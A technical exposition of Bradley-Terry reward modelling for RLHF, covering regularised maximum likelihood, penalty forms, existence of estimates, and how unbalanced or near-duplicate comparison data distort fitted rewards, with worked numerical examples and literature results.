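# Regularised maximum likelihood reward models under the Bradley-Terry model, and how unbalanced comparison data changes them

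## How pairwise comparisons become a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write down what makes a response good. Developers therefore collect choices between pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single number. They then train the language model further to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence, which now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

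The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, is the usual way to turn choices into numerical rewards. Fitting it means finding the rewards that maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded choices minus a penalty on large rewards. The resulting regularised maximum likelihood estimate (regularised MLE) reflects what annotators prefer, but it can also reflect which responses they saw, how often and in how many versions, which are largely by-products of how the data were produced.

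### One prompt, start to finish

For example, a language model already trained to follow instructions is given the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and produces two responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. An annotator reads both and picks the river metaphor.

The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Training adjusts its weights so that the river response scores above the weaver response, and does the same for many thousands of other choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had contractors rank between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking supplied between 6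 and 36 comparisons.

In the last stage the language model under training, known as the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. The policy's weights then move to increase

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from that of a reference model, normally the same language model before this stage. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and discourages it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, in which the best policy produces each response with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

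Suppose the river's reward exceeds the weaver's by ln 4, about 1.39. Training then multiplies the odds of river against weaver by 4 when β = 1, and by 4¹⁰, more than a million, when β = 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a weak penalty can magnify errors that looked minor when the reward model was fitted.

### The Bradley-Terry probability

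Fix a prompt and write x and y for two responses to it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that x beats y with probability

P(x beats y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. For a reward gap of ln 4 this gives 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so annotators should pick the river 80% of the time. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, here four to one.

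This makes the model quite restrictive, because reward gaps add, so odds multiply. If the river beats the weaver at four to one, and the weaver beats a third metaphor at four to one, then under the model the river must beat the third at sixteen to one, or about 94% of the time. Real annotators' choices may not fit this pattern.

The formula depends only on the difference r(x) − r(y), so rewards of 1.39 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101.39 and 100. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt to the reward also leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent reward functions also lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty.

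If a reward model gives 5 to a poem and 3 to a solution of a maths problem, the gap of 2 comes from the network's shared weights, its starting point and whatever convention fixes the zero, not from any comparison of poems with maths. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Comparisons between responses to different prompts would link the reward scales of those prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for collecting them in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, but this is not the usual practice.

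### From choices to a likelihood

Let n(x,y) be the comparison count, the number of times annotators compared x with y, and let w(x,y) be the number of those comparisons that x won. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor σ(r(x) − r(y)) for each time some x beat some y. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = Σ w(x,y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

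with the sum running over all ordered pairs, so that wins for y over x have their own term.

With a single pair, the maximum is easy to find. Suppose the river won 8 of 10 comparisons with the weaver, and let d be the river's reward minus the weaver's. The log-likelihood is 8 log σ(d) + 2 log σ(−d), and its derivative is 8 − 10σ(d). Setting this to zero gives σ(d) = 0.8, which is exactly the observed win rate, so d = ln 4. If the river had won all ten, the likelihood would keep rising as d grew and would have no maximum at any finite d, which is one reason for the penalty on large rewards.

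With several alternatives, the reward gaps constrain one another, so the fit may not match every pair's data exactly. A neural network adds further constraints because it computes every reward from the same weights. Training still reduces the same loss for each comparison, −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one). A gap of ln 4 gives a loss of 0.22 if the chosen response has the higher reward and 1.61 if the rejected one does.

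Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, r(x) = θ · φ(x), where φ(x) might list its length, its tone and so on. The probability that x beats y is then σ(θ · (φ(x) − φ(y))), so the regression has no intercept and its inputs are the differences between the two responses' features. Giving every response its own free reward is the special case where the input has +1 in the position for x, −1 in the position for y and zeros elsewhere. A neural reward model replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function but uses the same loss.

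Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula for the best policy to express a response's reward as β log(policy probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in every comparison, so a developer can put the expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and train the language model directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

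### What counts as an alternative

An alternative is one of the things compared. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out that in RLHF an alternative could be a response to a fixed prompt, a prompt together with its response, or the language model that wrote the response. The term usually has the first meaning. The choice matters mostly because it determines how much data there is about each alternative.

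Public leaderboards compare language models. In the Chatbot Arena, an example cited by Sun and colleagues, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. This resembles a sports league, and the Bradley-Terry model is good at estimating one score per player. Reward modelling compares individual responses, often freshly generated for a single comparison, so N responses come with only about N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues put the theoretical minimum for estimating N separate scores at the order of N log N comparisons, so data of this kind is too sparse to estimate a separate reward for each response. Any successful fit must therefore treat responses with similar features as similar.

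If each alternative is a prompt with its response, nearly all pairs of alternatives have no comparisons, because annotators hardly ever compare responses to different prompts.

### Two forms of imbalance

Comparison data can be unbalanced because some pairs are compared much more often than others, or because one kind of response appears in many versions. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

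Comparison data can be unbalanced in two ways. First, some pairs may be compared much less often than others, which leaves some reward gaps poorly estimated. For example, three distinct responses to the time prompt might be about a river, a weaver and a pickpocket, with 1,000 comparisons of river against weaver and five for each of the other pairs. Second, some responses may be near-duplicates, which can shift the fitted rewards however much data there is, if annotators disagree. Suppose three responses are about rivers and one is about a weaver, and each of the six pairs is compared ten times. The counts are even, but half of the sixty comparisons are between two river responses, and the weaver response is compared only with those three.

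Prompt collection produces some of the unevenness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a dataset for which crowdworkers could raise any topic they liked. Early on, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harmful answers. The second held 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 from such attempts, and all 22,000 in the third were for helpfulness, so responses from the later, better models appear almost entirely in helpfulness comparisons.

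Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from users of OpenAI's service. They removed prompts with long shared openings and capped each user at 200, but 45.6% of the prompts still asked for open-ended generation and only 1.9% for extracting information from a text. Public collections are also unbalanced. Over 95% of the 40 million pairs in the dataset behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) are in English.

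Differences in the number of comparisons per prompt matter because a reward model shares its weights across all prompts. If every response had its own free reward, the likelihood would split into a separate problem for each prompt, and the imbalance between prompts would be harmless. The shared weights are also why Ouyang and colleagues divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Without that step, a prompt with nine ranked responses (36 pairs) would carry six times the weight of a prompt with four (6 pairs).

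Repeated sampling from one language model is the most obvious source of near-duplicates. Lambert reports that developers prefer comparisons between responses from the model they are training or its close relatives, and a single model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of these sets of 50, the average similarity between the responses' embeddings exceeded 0.8.

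That figure probably overstates the duplication, because some of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas also pass the 0.8 threshold.

Their own count of ideas is easier to interpret. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. If two of these responses were drawn at random, both would use a river in about 72% of cases, and neither would in only about 2%. The high share of rivers therefore creates both imbalances, because many responses use the same metaphor and very few comparisons are between two other metaphors. Time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics they tried, so the imbalances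 should usually be smaller for other prompts.

Sometimes a kind of response barely appears. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response reflecting traditional values, although many of the 15,000 people they surveyed in five countries preferred such responses. If a grieving user would like a religious answer but the model offers only secular ones, adding more annotators will not reveal that preference.

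Deliberate choices add to the imbalance. *TaP* (2025), a system for generating preference data, collected responses from 65 models for each prompt, enough for 2,080 pairs. It sorted the responses into five clusters and kept one from each, which reduces near-duplicates, but it always kept the response from GPT-4, so that model appears under every prompt. Lambert describes another common recipe, which pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, so the lower-rated responses are never compared with each other. Procaccia and colleagues note that someone trying to manipulate the fitted rewards could add paraphrases of one answer to the data.

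### What the fit assumes

Claims about what the fitted rewards mean rest on five assumptions, and ordinary preference data strain most of them.

- There is one shared reward function, and annotators differ from it only by noise. Agreement rates say little about whether this holds. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed 73% of the time, but if everyone shared the same rewards and the win rate were 80%, two annotators would still agree on only 68% of such pairs (0.8² + 0.2²).
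- The link between reward gaps and choices is logistic. Sun and colleagues show that this follows if each annotator judges a response by its true reward plus a personal error, and the difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution. Normally distributed errors would give a different model, Thurstone's of 1927.
- Labels are independent. Pairs taken from one person's ranking plainly are not, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.
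- There are enough comparisons for observed win rates to be close to the true ones. The theory of Procaccia and colleagues requires this for every pair of alternatives, whereas a freshly sampled response usually appears in one comparison.
- The reward class is flexible enough to contain a function that reproduces the true choice probabilities. When it does, the model is well-specified, and otherwise it is misspecified. Being well-specified also requires the logistic link to hold for the population as a whole, so a very large network can still be misspecified if people's choices do not fit any single set of rewards.

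## The penalty term and what it does to the fitted rewards

The regularised MLE is the set of rewards that maximises

Σ w(x,y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − (λ/2) Σ r(x)²,

where the first sum runs over ordered pairs, the second runs over alternatives, and λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The penalty is negligible for rewards near zero and grows with the square of each reward. The theorems about this estimator give every alternative its own free reward, which makes the mathematics tractable but leaves out the shared weights of a neural network.

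### Counting comparisons or counting pairs

Write p(x,y) for the observed win rate of x against y, which is w(x,y)/n(x,y). The log-likelihood is then

Σ n(x,y) · p(x,y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

so a pair with 1,000 comparisons has 200 times the weight of a pair with five. This is the count form, and it is the actual likelihood of the data. Procaccia and colleagues analyse a different objective, which drops n(x,y):

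Σ p(x,y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − (λ/2) Σ r(x)².

In this proportion form every pair counts equally, however often annotators compared it.

If annotators compared every pair exactly n times, the count form's likelihood is n times the proportion form's, so without a penalty the same rewards maximise both. With a penalty, λ in the count form has the same effect as λ/n in the proportion form. The unpenalised forms also agree, whatever the counts, if some set of rewards reproduces every observed win rate exactly, because those rewards maximise each pair's term separately.

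When some pairs are compared more often than others, the count form and the proportion form can disagree even about whether two responses differ in reward. Suppose the river metaphor won 600 of 1,000 comparisons with the weaver metaphor, the weaver won three of five with the pickpocket metaphor, and the pickpocket won three of five with the river. Each metaphor has one win rate of 60% and one of 40%, so the proportion form gives all three the same reward. The count form gives the river a reward about 0.40 higher than the weaver's, with the pickpocket's halfway between them.

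The count form looks more sensible here, since five comparisons can hardly distinguish 60% from 40%. But the rewards it fits depend on how often the developer showed each pair, which has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. The proportion form avoids this but treats five comparisons as being as informative as 1,000. It suits a theory that assumes plenty of data on every pair, and it is defined only if every pair has been compared at least once. Ordinary training code averages the loss over recorded comparisons, so it follows the count form.

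Papers also scale the objective differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) weights all pairs equally but averages the loss over pairs instead of adding it up. With m alternatives, its λ is equivalent to λ · m(m − 1)/2 in the proportion form above, or 45λ for ten alternatives. Values of λ from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the scaling.

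### When the likelihood has no maximum

If the river beats the weaver in all ten of their comparisons, no finite set of rewards maximises the likelihood. The same is true when a group of alternatives wins every comparison it has with alternatives outside the group. Adding the same amount t to every reward in the group leaves the gaps within the group and the gaps outside it unchanged, but makes the observed result of every comparison between a member and a non-member more likely under the model. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as t grows.

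Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 proved that this is the only obstacle, apart from the free constant. The likelihood has a finite maximum, unique up to that constant, exactly when any split of the alternatives into two groups gives each group at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition in terms of a graph with an arrow from x to y whenever x has beaten y at least once. The condition holds if every alternative can be reached from every other by following arrows.

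*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the unpenalised maximum likelihood estimate may not exist even when the comparisons link all the alternatives, because one group of alternatives might win every comparison with the rest. If annotators never compared two groups with each other, each group can still have well-defined rewards, but the data do not fix the level of one group relative to the other.

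Nobody can check the condition before the results are in. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) therefore bounds the chance that it will hold, using a simpler requirement that implies it: the comparisons link all the alternatives, and in every compared pair each side wins at least once. Suppose there are m alternatives, every compared pair has at least L comparisons, and the true values of exp(r) differ by at most a factor κ. If the comparisons link all the alternatives, the requirement holds with probability at least

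1 − m(m − 1) · (κ/(1 + κ))^L.

For four alternatives and κ = 4, the bound is above 98% with thirty comparisons per pair. With ten comparisons per pair it is negative and so gives no assurance, although the condition may well hold.

Reward-model data are usually far from this regime. A response that appears in only one comparison has either won or lost every comparison it was in, so the unpenalised fit with free rewards sends the gap between it and its opponent to infinity. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, treat this as a logistic regression problem, which also arises when some weighted sum of features predicts every recorded outcome correctly. Doubling the weights then makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. A neural network large enough to rank all its training pairs correctly has the same problem, since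 doubling the weights of its final layer doubles every gap.

### How the penalty gives one finite answer

The log-likelihood is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, so it cannot have several separate peaks. It can still have a flat ridge, because adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change its value. The total unpenalised loss is therefore not strictly convex as a function of the rewards, although Siththaranjan and colleagues describe it that way. Each pair's loss is strictly convex as a function of that pair's reward gap.

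The penalty removes the ridge because it curves by the same amount, λ, in every direction. It also rules out infinite rewards, because the log-likelihood is never above zero and the penalty grows without limit as the rewards do. So every dataset has exactly one best set of rewards, even if the river won every comparison.

The same curvature limits the error from imperfect optimisation. If training stops with the objective within ε of its best value, the straight-line distance between the fitted rewards and the exact solution is at most √(2ε/λ). For λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.14. Procaccia and colleagues rely on a bound of this type in their proofs. The bound weakens as λ shrinks, and for a very small λ the solution is unique in theory but hard to compute accurately in practice.

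Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the likelihood, so the penalty alone determines that constant. The sum of squares is smallest when the rewards average zero, so the fitted rewards always sum to zero. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the rewards sum to zero within each prompt, and a reward of zero is the average for the responses to that prompt in the data.

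Whether the likelihood has a finite maximum depends on the choices in the data rather than the number of annotators, although Procaccia and colleagues introduce the penalty as necessary once there is more than one annotator. One person who picks the river ten times out of ten is enough to leave the likelihood without a maximum. If every annotator follows their own Bradley-Terry model, all the true win rates lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the likelihood for a representative dataset has a finite maximum however many people contributed. The penalty is still needed in that case to fix the additive constant in the rewards.

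### The penalty as a prior

In the count form, the penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior under which the rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The log density of this prior is a constant plus −(λ/2) r(x)² for each reward. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior is the log-likelihood plus this log density, up to a constant, so the regularised MLE is the most probable set of rewards given the data. With λ = 0.1, the prior standard deviation is about 3.2 for each reward and 4.5 for the gap between two of them, so a gap of ln 4, about 1.4, is well within one standard deviation.

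This reading does not carry over well to the proportion form. With n comparisons of every pair, a penalty of λ in the proportion form corresponds to nλ in the count form. At λ = 0.1 and 1,000 comparisons per pair, the implied prior has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and collecting more data would narrow it further. A fixed penalty in the count form matters less as comparisons accumulate, but in the proportion form it shrinks the rewards by the same amount however many comparisons there are, unless the developer lowers λ.

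### The first-order condition

At the maximum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference to the objective. For a pair with win rate p(x,y) and n(x,y) comparisons, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap r(x) − r(y) is n(x,y) · [p(x,y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))]. Raising r(x) widens the gap between x and every opponent at once, so these derivatives add up. The derivative of the penalty is λ r(x). Setting the two equal gives, for every alternative x,

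Σ n(x,y) · [p(x,y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))] = λ r(x),

where the sum runs over all opponents y.

The left side is the number of comparisons x won minus the number the fitted rewards predict. Without a penalty, the two numbers match for every alternative, even when the fit is wrong about individual pairs. In the three-metaphor example, the count form slightly underpredicts the river's wins over the weaver and overpredicts its wins over the pickpocket, but the errors cancel in its total. With a penalty, an alternative with a positive reward has won more often than the model predicts, and one with a negative reward has won less often.

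The condition also limits the size of the rewards. Its left side cannot exceed the number of comparisons that x took part in, so the reward of x can be no larger in size than that number divided by λ. This is one reason why rarely compared alternatives end up with rewards near zero.

For the proportion form, drop n(x,y):

Σ [p(x,y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))] = λ r(x).

Dividing by the number of alternatives, m, turns the sums into average win rates, so the observed average minus the fitted average equals (λ/m) · r(x). Procaccia and colleagues state their theorem with averages but leave λ undivided. Their proof uses sums, so the version with averages needs λ/m. The slip changes the size of the rewards but not their order, which in the proportion form always follows the Borda score.

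### One pair, worked through

Take the river and the weaver again, with an 80% win rate for the river, the proportion form and λ = 0.1. The two rewards sum to zero, so if the gap is d, the river's reward is d/2. The first-order condition for the river is

0.8 − σ(d) = 0.1 · d/2 = 0.05d.

The gap d must be smaller than its unpenalised value of ln 4, about 1.39, for σ(d) to be below 0.8. Trial and error gives d ≈ 1.08, where σ(d) is about 0.746 and both sides are about 0.054. The model now predicts that the river wins 75% of the time instead of 80%. If λ had been left undivided in the version with averages, the gap would have been about 0.90.

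Repeating the calculation for other results out of ten comparisons gives these gaps:

| River's wins out of ten | No penalty | Proportion form, λ = 0.1 | Count form, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 10 | no finite value | 2.13 | 3.91 |

The proportion form would give the same 2.13 if the river had won one comparison out of one, or 1,000 out of 1,000.

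When the penalty shrinks the gap from 1.39 to 1.08, the next stage of training, at β = 0.1, multiplies the odds of river against weaver by about 48,000 instead of about a million. The penalty also compresses strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones. In the proportion form, the gap loses 17% of its size at six wins and 30% at nine. The developer therefore can't undo the shrinkage for every gap by choosing a smaller β.

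### What developers use instead

The standard reward-model loss in Lambert's book has no penalty on rewards. Stopping training early usually limits their growth instead. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for one epoch, a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. The gaps between rewards start small and each comparison widens them a little, so they are still finite when training ends, even if the likelihood has no maximum. Their size depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the starting weights. Early stopping has no explicit λ, and the first-order condition need not hold, because training stops before the derivatives reach zero.

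Weight decay is closer to the textbook penalty, but it penalises the network's squared weights instead of its squared rewards. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes it as a normal prior centred on zero for the weights and warns that this can harm a pre-trained model, whose useful abilities are stored in nonzero weights. For a reward of the form θ · φ(x), penalising θ is the same as penalising the rewards only when each alternative has its own feature. Otherwise, responses with similar features receive similar rewards, which is usually desirable but makes this a different estimator. With a deep network, the objective is no longer concave in the weights, so a unique solution is no longer guaranteed.

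Some developers add a term that centres the rewards on zero. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tests a penalty on the squared sum of the chosen and rejected rewards. This looks like the textbook penalty but does a different job, as a line of algebra shows:

r(x)² + r(y)² = ½ (r(x) + r(y))² + ½ (r(x) − r(y))².

The textbook penalty shrinks both the sum of the two rewards in a comparison and the gap between them. Centring penalises only the sum, which fixes the additive constant but doesn't directly limit the gap. If each response has a free reward and appears in only one comparison, rewards of 50 and −50 incur no penalty, and the gap can still grow without bound. If three responses are all compared with one another, every pair can sum to zero only when all three rewards are zero, so centring does shrink the gaps in that case. *BaseReward* tried coefficients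 from 0 to 0.1 for the centring term and left it out of its default recipe.

Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, used by Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, adds λ times the square of the average reward in each training batch to the loss. They present it as a check on extreme rewards. However, the derivative of this term is the same for every response in the batch, chosen or rejected, so it pushes all their rewards up or down together and has no direct effect on the gaps between them. If the rewards were free parameters and each response appeared in only one comparison, each pair could be centred on zero without changing its gap, and the term would vanish. Any effect on the gaps must therefore come through the network's shared weights, and none of the theorems about the regularised MLE apply.

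The batch penalty seemed to help in their experiments. They trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons, using a separate reward model to supply the labels and serve as a known standard. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training did poorly on responses from language models not represented in the training data. In one case, its rank correlation with the standard was 0.705 on new prompts but 0.587 when both the prompts and the models that wrote the responses were new. The batch penalty gave the best agreement with the standard in all four test settings. A loss that pushed chosen rewards up and rejected rewards down separately did worse than ordinary training, which fits their view that large rewards are part of the problem. Dividing each reward gap by the size of the two rewards, which keeps the predicted win rate from exceeding about 80%, also did worse than ordinary training.

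The results with an 8-billion-parameter reward model are less clear-cut. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, a batch penalty with λ = 0.001 raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.8% to 52.1% but lowered it on the easy ones from 88.4% to 85.0%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 70.1% to 70.2%. Hong and colleagues compared their model with a published one they had not trained, so some of the difference may come from other details of training. When they used the two reward models to train a small language model, the penalty cut average response length by 39% and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for length, from 8.41% to 9.02%. The "7% increase" in their abstract is this gain of 0.61 percentage points as a share of the starting value.

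## What the fit guarantees when Bradley-Terry holds, and what rare comparisons do

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and everyone shares one reward function, unbalanced data make the estimated rewards less precise, but with enough comparisons they still approach the true rewards. In practice, the rarest comparisons may appear only once or twice, and the estimates there can be so imprecise that the wrong option gets the higher reward.

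### Why imbalance washes out in the limit

Let s(x,y) be the share of comparisons that go to the pair x and y. As comparisons accumulate with these shares fixed, the log-likelihood per comparison approaches

Σ s(x,y) · [p\* log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (1 − p\*) log σ(r(y) − r(x))],

where the sum runs over pairs and p\* is the true probability that x beats y. Each bracket is largest when the predicted win rate equals p\*. The true rewards achieve this for every pair at once, so it makes no difference how the shares weight the brackets. If the compared pairs link all the alternatives, no other rewards do as well, apart from the free additive constant.

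This property is called consistency. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, state it for any fixed distribution over pairs, although it also requires the linking condition. A fixed penalty preserves consistency in the count form, but in the proportion form λ has to shrink as data accumulate. Consistency also requires a single set of rewards that fits every pair. When annotators disagree, there may be no such set, and each pair's share of the comparisons can then affect the fitted rewards even with infinite data.

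For a pair compared n times with true win rate p, the standard error of the fitted gap is roughly 1/√(n · p(1 − p)) if no other comparisons affect it. At a true gap of 1, where p is 0.73, the standard error is 0.07 for 1,000 comparisons and about 1.0 for five. The formula is only a rough guide for five comparisons, but an error of that size could easily hide the whole gap.

Indirect comparisons also help estimate the gap between two responses. If x and z are linked only through y, the variance of the estimated gap between x and z is the sum of the variances of the estimated x–y and y–z gaps. The variances of separate routes combine like resistors in parallel, so each extra route lowers the overall variance.

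### The shape of the comparison graph

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, show how the accuracy of the whole set of estimated rewards depends on which pairs annotators compare. They assume that the comparisons link all m alternatives and that no reward exceeds a known bound in absolute value. Some bound is necessary because the worst-case error is infinite if the true rewards can be arbitrarily large. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* calls it "arguably impractical" to assume that the analyst knows the bound, and gives guarantees for the ordinary MLE without that knowledge.

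With N comparisons among m alternatives, the smallest achievable sum of squared errors over all the rewards is of the order m²/N. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all pairs achieves this, and so does a star, in which every comparison involves the same central alternative. Participation in a star is about as uneven as it can be, because the central alternative fills half of all the places in the data, but the accuracy is still optimal up to a constant factor.

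The fit is less accurate when only a few compared pairs connect large groups of alternatives. If the alternatives form a chain, each compared only with its neighbours, the worst-case error is between the order of m³/N and m⁴/N. The same range holds for a barbell, in which two groups are thoroughly compared internally but only one pair connects them. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the chain and the barbell had the largest errors, and the star and the even design had the smallest.

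For example, if 20 responses have equal true reward, 9,100 comparisons spread evenly over all 190 pairs give every reward gap a standard error of about 0.09. The same number of comparisons could instead be split between two groups of ten responses, with 100 on each pair within a group and 100 on a single pair that joins the groups. Gaps within a group would still have a standard error of about 0.09, but most gaps between the groups would have a standard error of 0.24. The errors between groups are also correlated, because if the joining pair's gap is estimated 0.2 too high, one whole group's rewards are 0.2 too high relative to the other's.

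Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, study whether the regularised MLE itself finds the best K alternatives, which is closer to what a developer needs. They assume that each pair enters the data independently with the same probability, and that annotators compare each chosen pair equally often. If M is the average number of comparisons per alternative, then with high probability the largest relative error in any exp(r) is of the order √(log m / M), so no single alternative has a much worse error than the rest. The regularised MLE recovers the exact top K once M exceeds a constant times log m / Δ², where Δ is the difference in exp(r) between the K-th and the next alternative, divided by the largest exp(r). No method can reduce the required M by more than a constant factor.

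This result covers only mildly unbalanced data. Some of the chosen pairs may be compared more often than others, but the least-compared pair must still meet the required count, and extra comparisons of other pairs do not count towards it. The true values of exp(r) must also lie within a fixed factor κ of one another. For large κ, the number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows with κ⁴.

Their penalty is substantial. They use the proportion form over the compared pairs, and λ grows as √(M log m) when converted to the count form. One of their simulations compared a quarter of the pairs among 200 alternatives, 20 times each. Their rule then gives λ ≈ 7.3, or about 146 in the count form. Each alternative has roughly 1,000 comparisons, so the data still outweigh the penalty. The unpenalised fit did about as well in their simulations, and they left open whether the theory needs the penalty.

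They also left uneven graphs open. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) has since bounded the largest error for any fixed graph. *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024) starts from pairs chosen uniformly at random and lets an adversary add genuine comparisons between any pairs it chooses. These additions can make the graph lopsided and break the usual proofs. The paper reweights the comparisons to restore balance and comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible sample size. It is unknown whether the ordinary MLE would do as well without reweighting.

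### Accurate on average over the data

Reward models share information between responses through features, so an error bound for them has to work with features too. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum θ\* · φ(x) of k known features. The feature vectors have length at most L and the weights have length at most B. For N independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, they measure the error of the fitted weights θ by

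(θ − θ\*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ\*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, meaning the average of vvᵀ over the comparisons and v is the difference between the two responses' features. Multiplying this out gives the squared error of the fitted reward gap, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset.

Their bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the square root of this average is at most a constant times

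√((k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N)).

At the true weights, the slope of the average loss comes only from label noise, and its size is about √(k/N) when measured relative to Σ. The loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction the data cover. The proof uses these two facts to show that the distance between the fitted and true weights is at most the size of that slope divided by the curvature.

γ is the smallest value of σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) over the gaps g that the assumptions allow. If gaps can be as large as 4, γ is 0.018 and the bound is about 57 times larger than it would be with γ = 1. The lemma gives γ for gaps up to LB, but two responses can differ by 2LB, and the proof uses 2LB. The full version of the bound also includes a λ to handle directions that the data don't cover at all. The estimator is an MLE restricted to weights of length at most B, with no penalty.

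Shah and colleagues give the same kind of bound for free rewards, and theirs does not depend on the shape of the graph. Even the chain and the barbell have small errors by this measure. This is because the measure weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so rare pairs contribute little to the error.

Suppose 1,000 comparisons are between the river and weaver metaphors and one is between the river and the pickpocket. With a root-mean-square gap error of only 0.05, the river–pickpocket gap can still be wrong by 0.05 × √1001, or about 1.6, if the river–weaver gap is exactly right. In general, the error for a pair with a share s of the data can be as large as 1/√s times the root-mean-square error.

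The spectral gap of the comparison graph measures the same thing for all the rewards together. It is the smallest average squared gap error, weighted by the data, that reward errors can produce when they sum to zero and their squares sum to 1. It is 1 for three alternatives compared evenly and about 0.0015 for the 1,000-to-1 dataset. Shah and colleagues' upper bound on the squared error of the rewards is inversely proportional to the spectral gap, so it is about 670 times larger for the 1,000-to-1 dataset than for the even comparisons.

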